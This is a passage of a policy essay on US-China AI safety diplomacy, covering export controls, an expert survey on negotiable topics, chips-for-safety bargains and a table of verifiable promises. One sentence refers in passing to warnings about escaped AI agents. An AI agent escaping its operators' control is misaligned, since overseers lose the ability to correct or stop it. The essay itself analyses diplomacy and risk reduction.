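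He therefore recommended a narrow dialogue on safety combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls. In May he estimated that closing the loopholes in those controls could lengthen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Chinese leaders who saw little hope of catching up and feared American models would then want an agreement that also restrained the United States. They would keep it because they expected Washington to catch them if they cheated.

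The September agreement is consistent with this argument. McGuire predicted only that China would refuse terms that stopped it from catching up, and a dialogue and a warning channel require Beijing to give up almost nothing.

His proposed solution is less convincing than his account of the problem. Strategists who believe that Moscow weakened itself by making concessions are unlikely to want China to make concessions when it is weakest. Kimmel noted that China, which is behind in nuclear weapons, seems to be racing for parity instead of negotiating. The Soviet Union accepted its first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after it had roughly caught up. A very large American lead in AI might frighten Beijing into bargaining, but these cases suggest that it could just as easily make Beijing try harder to catch up.

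Kimmel accepts many of the sceptics' points. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent" of helping its companies. The promise soon failed, as it was almost bound to, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Kimmel also thinks that both governments may want to talk without acting, for example to look responsible or to have something to announce after a difficult summit.

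Kimmel nevertheless argues that some talks would make Americans safer, and surveyed 13 experts to find out which. Seven were former US officials who had negotiated with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six took part in unofficial talks or worked on AI safety. They scored 12 topics from 1 to 5, once for how much progress official talks could make and once for how much that progress would reduce serious risks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly everything.

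The topics with the best combined scores were nuclear risk, biological, chemical and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and the danger from non-state actors. The thirteen people came from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, so they cannot represent the whole field, and none could speak for Beijing. But the former officials' caution deserves some weight, because they had tried to reach agreements with China and knew how such attempts fail.

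McGuire would probably accept much of that list, since he also sees a shared interest in keeping biological weapons from terrorists. He and Kimmel disagree mainly about what has to happen first. Kimmel would start with easy exchanges of information and let a working group build on them, while McGuire expects such exchanges to achieve little until China is further behind.

Sheehan's argument for talks depends less on Chinese good faith than other arguments do. Chinese laboratories spend so much effort on compulsory tests that they do far less voluntary testing for extreme dangers than American laboratories do. If American officials explained how they test for such dangers, Chinese officials could improve their own testing purely to protect China, and Americans would benefit when the models spread abroad. Sheehan would keep the exchange fairly general, because testing methods can also help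 improve a model. In May Sheehan had very low expectations of a hotline. The two governments agreed to set one up four months later, but it is unclear whether they will use it.

### Chips for safety

The US Commerce Department requires a licence for sales to China of advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. According to Bessent, the best chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence in November 2026 was Nvidia's H200, which is in the company's second tier. The new rules of 16 November also restrict the chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Such renting was one of two loopholes that Anthropic had wanted the US government to close.

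McGuire wrote that Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on the country's AI. He expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. This may help explain why Chinese negotiators bring up chips whenever the Americans raise safety.

China's reluctance to buy American chips is harder to explain. Gewirtz pointed out that Chinese regulators, wary of depending on Washington, had stopped laboratories from buying Nvidia chips. In September Stan reported that the chips Washington had licensed were still not reaching China, and in November Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders". Beijing may want the controls lifted but not want the H200. It could be holding out for better chips, or for chipmaking equipment that would end its dependence, while Chinese manufacturers take over the domestic market.

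Some people see a possible bargain in which the United States would sell China better chips and China would accept limits on dangerous models. McGuire objects that the United States would be helping a rival catch up and then hoping that it kept its word. China could also drop its promises the day after the chips arrived, while the chips would work for years. The United States could issue licences in small batches as China carried out each step, but China could still use the chips already delivered if the deal collapsed.

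Bargaining over safety could also reduce cooperation. If Washington offered something in return for warnings about escaped agents, Beijing would have a reason to withhold warnings that it might otherwise have given freely. China also worries about being cheated, since it might change its laws and open its laboratories in return for chips, only for the next American president to cut off the supply.

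Kimmel would leave export controls to the trade talks, where officials already discuss them. Keeping them separate from the AI dialogue became harder in September, when the dialogue became part of the same talks. In November, Washington tightened the controls three days before the summit, and Xi still met Trump and asked for closer coordination on AI risks. This is some evidence that pressure and dialogue can go together, though the pressure did not produce any visible new Chinese commitment.

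### What each side could verify

Some promises are much easier to check than others, so McGuire's view that an agreement restricting Chinese AI would be impossible to verify is too sweeping.

| Promise | What the other side could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the incident channel | Test calls at any hour | Whether the person who answers has any authority |
| Report serious incidents | Whether a report matches the records of the damaged systems | Incidents that nobody abroad noticed |
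| Test models before release | Open-weight models, by repeating the tests | Models that a company keeps to itself |
| Keep humans in major military decisions | Published doctrine and some exercises | The software in real weapons, and how carefully officers review its advice |
| Limit the training of large models | Large data centres and their use of electricity | Training that a developer splits among many sites |

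Testing before release is easier for the United States than for China, because the best Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for something in return, such as detailed test results that an independent body has confirmed.

The military promise is the hardest to check, even if the two governments agree on what counts as "major". An officer who approves a thousand targets in 24 hours without breaks has about 86 seconds for each. A human would be involved every time, but might do little more than press a button. Outsiders could not tell whether this was happening, and an army could change the software overnight.

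The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is nearly as hard to check, but it is more likely to hold because neither president wants a machine to start a nuclear war. But in conventional fighting, if drones that wait for human permission lose to drones that do not, each side will suspect the other of having dropped the need for permission and will have a reason to drop it first.

Limits on training will have to wait for better verification methods, but the two governments could start by each running its own safety tests on the same two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, and comparing the results. They would learn whether they measure danger in the same way, and neither would have to open its laboratories to the other or license any chips.
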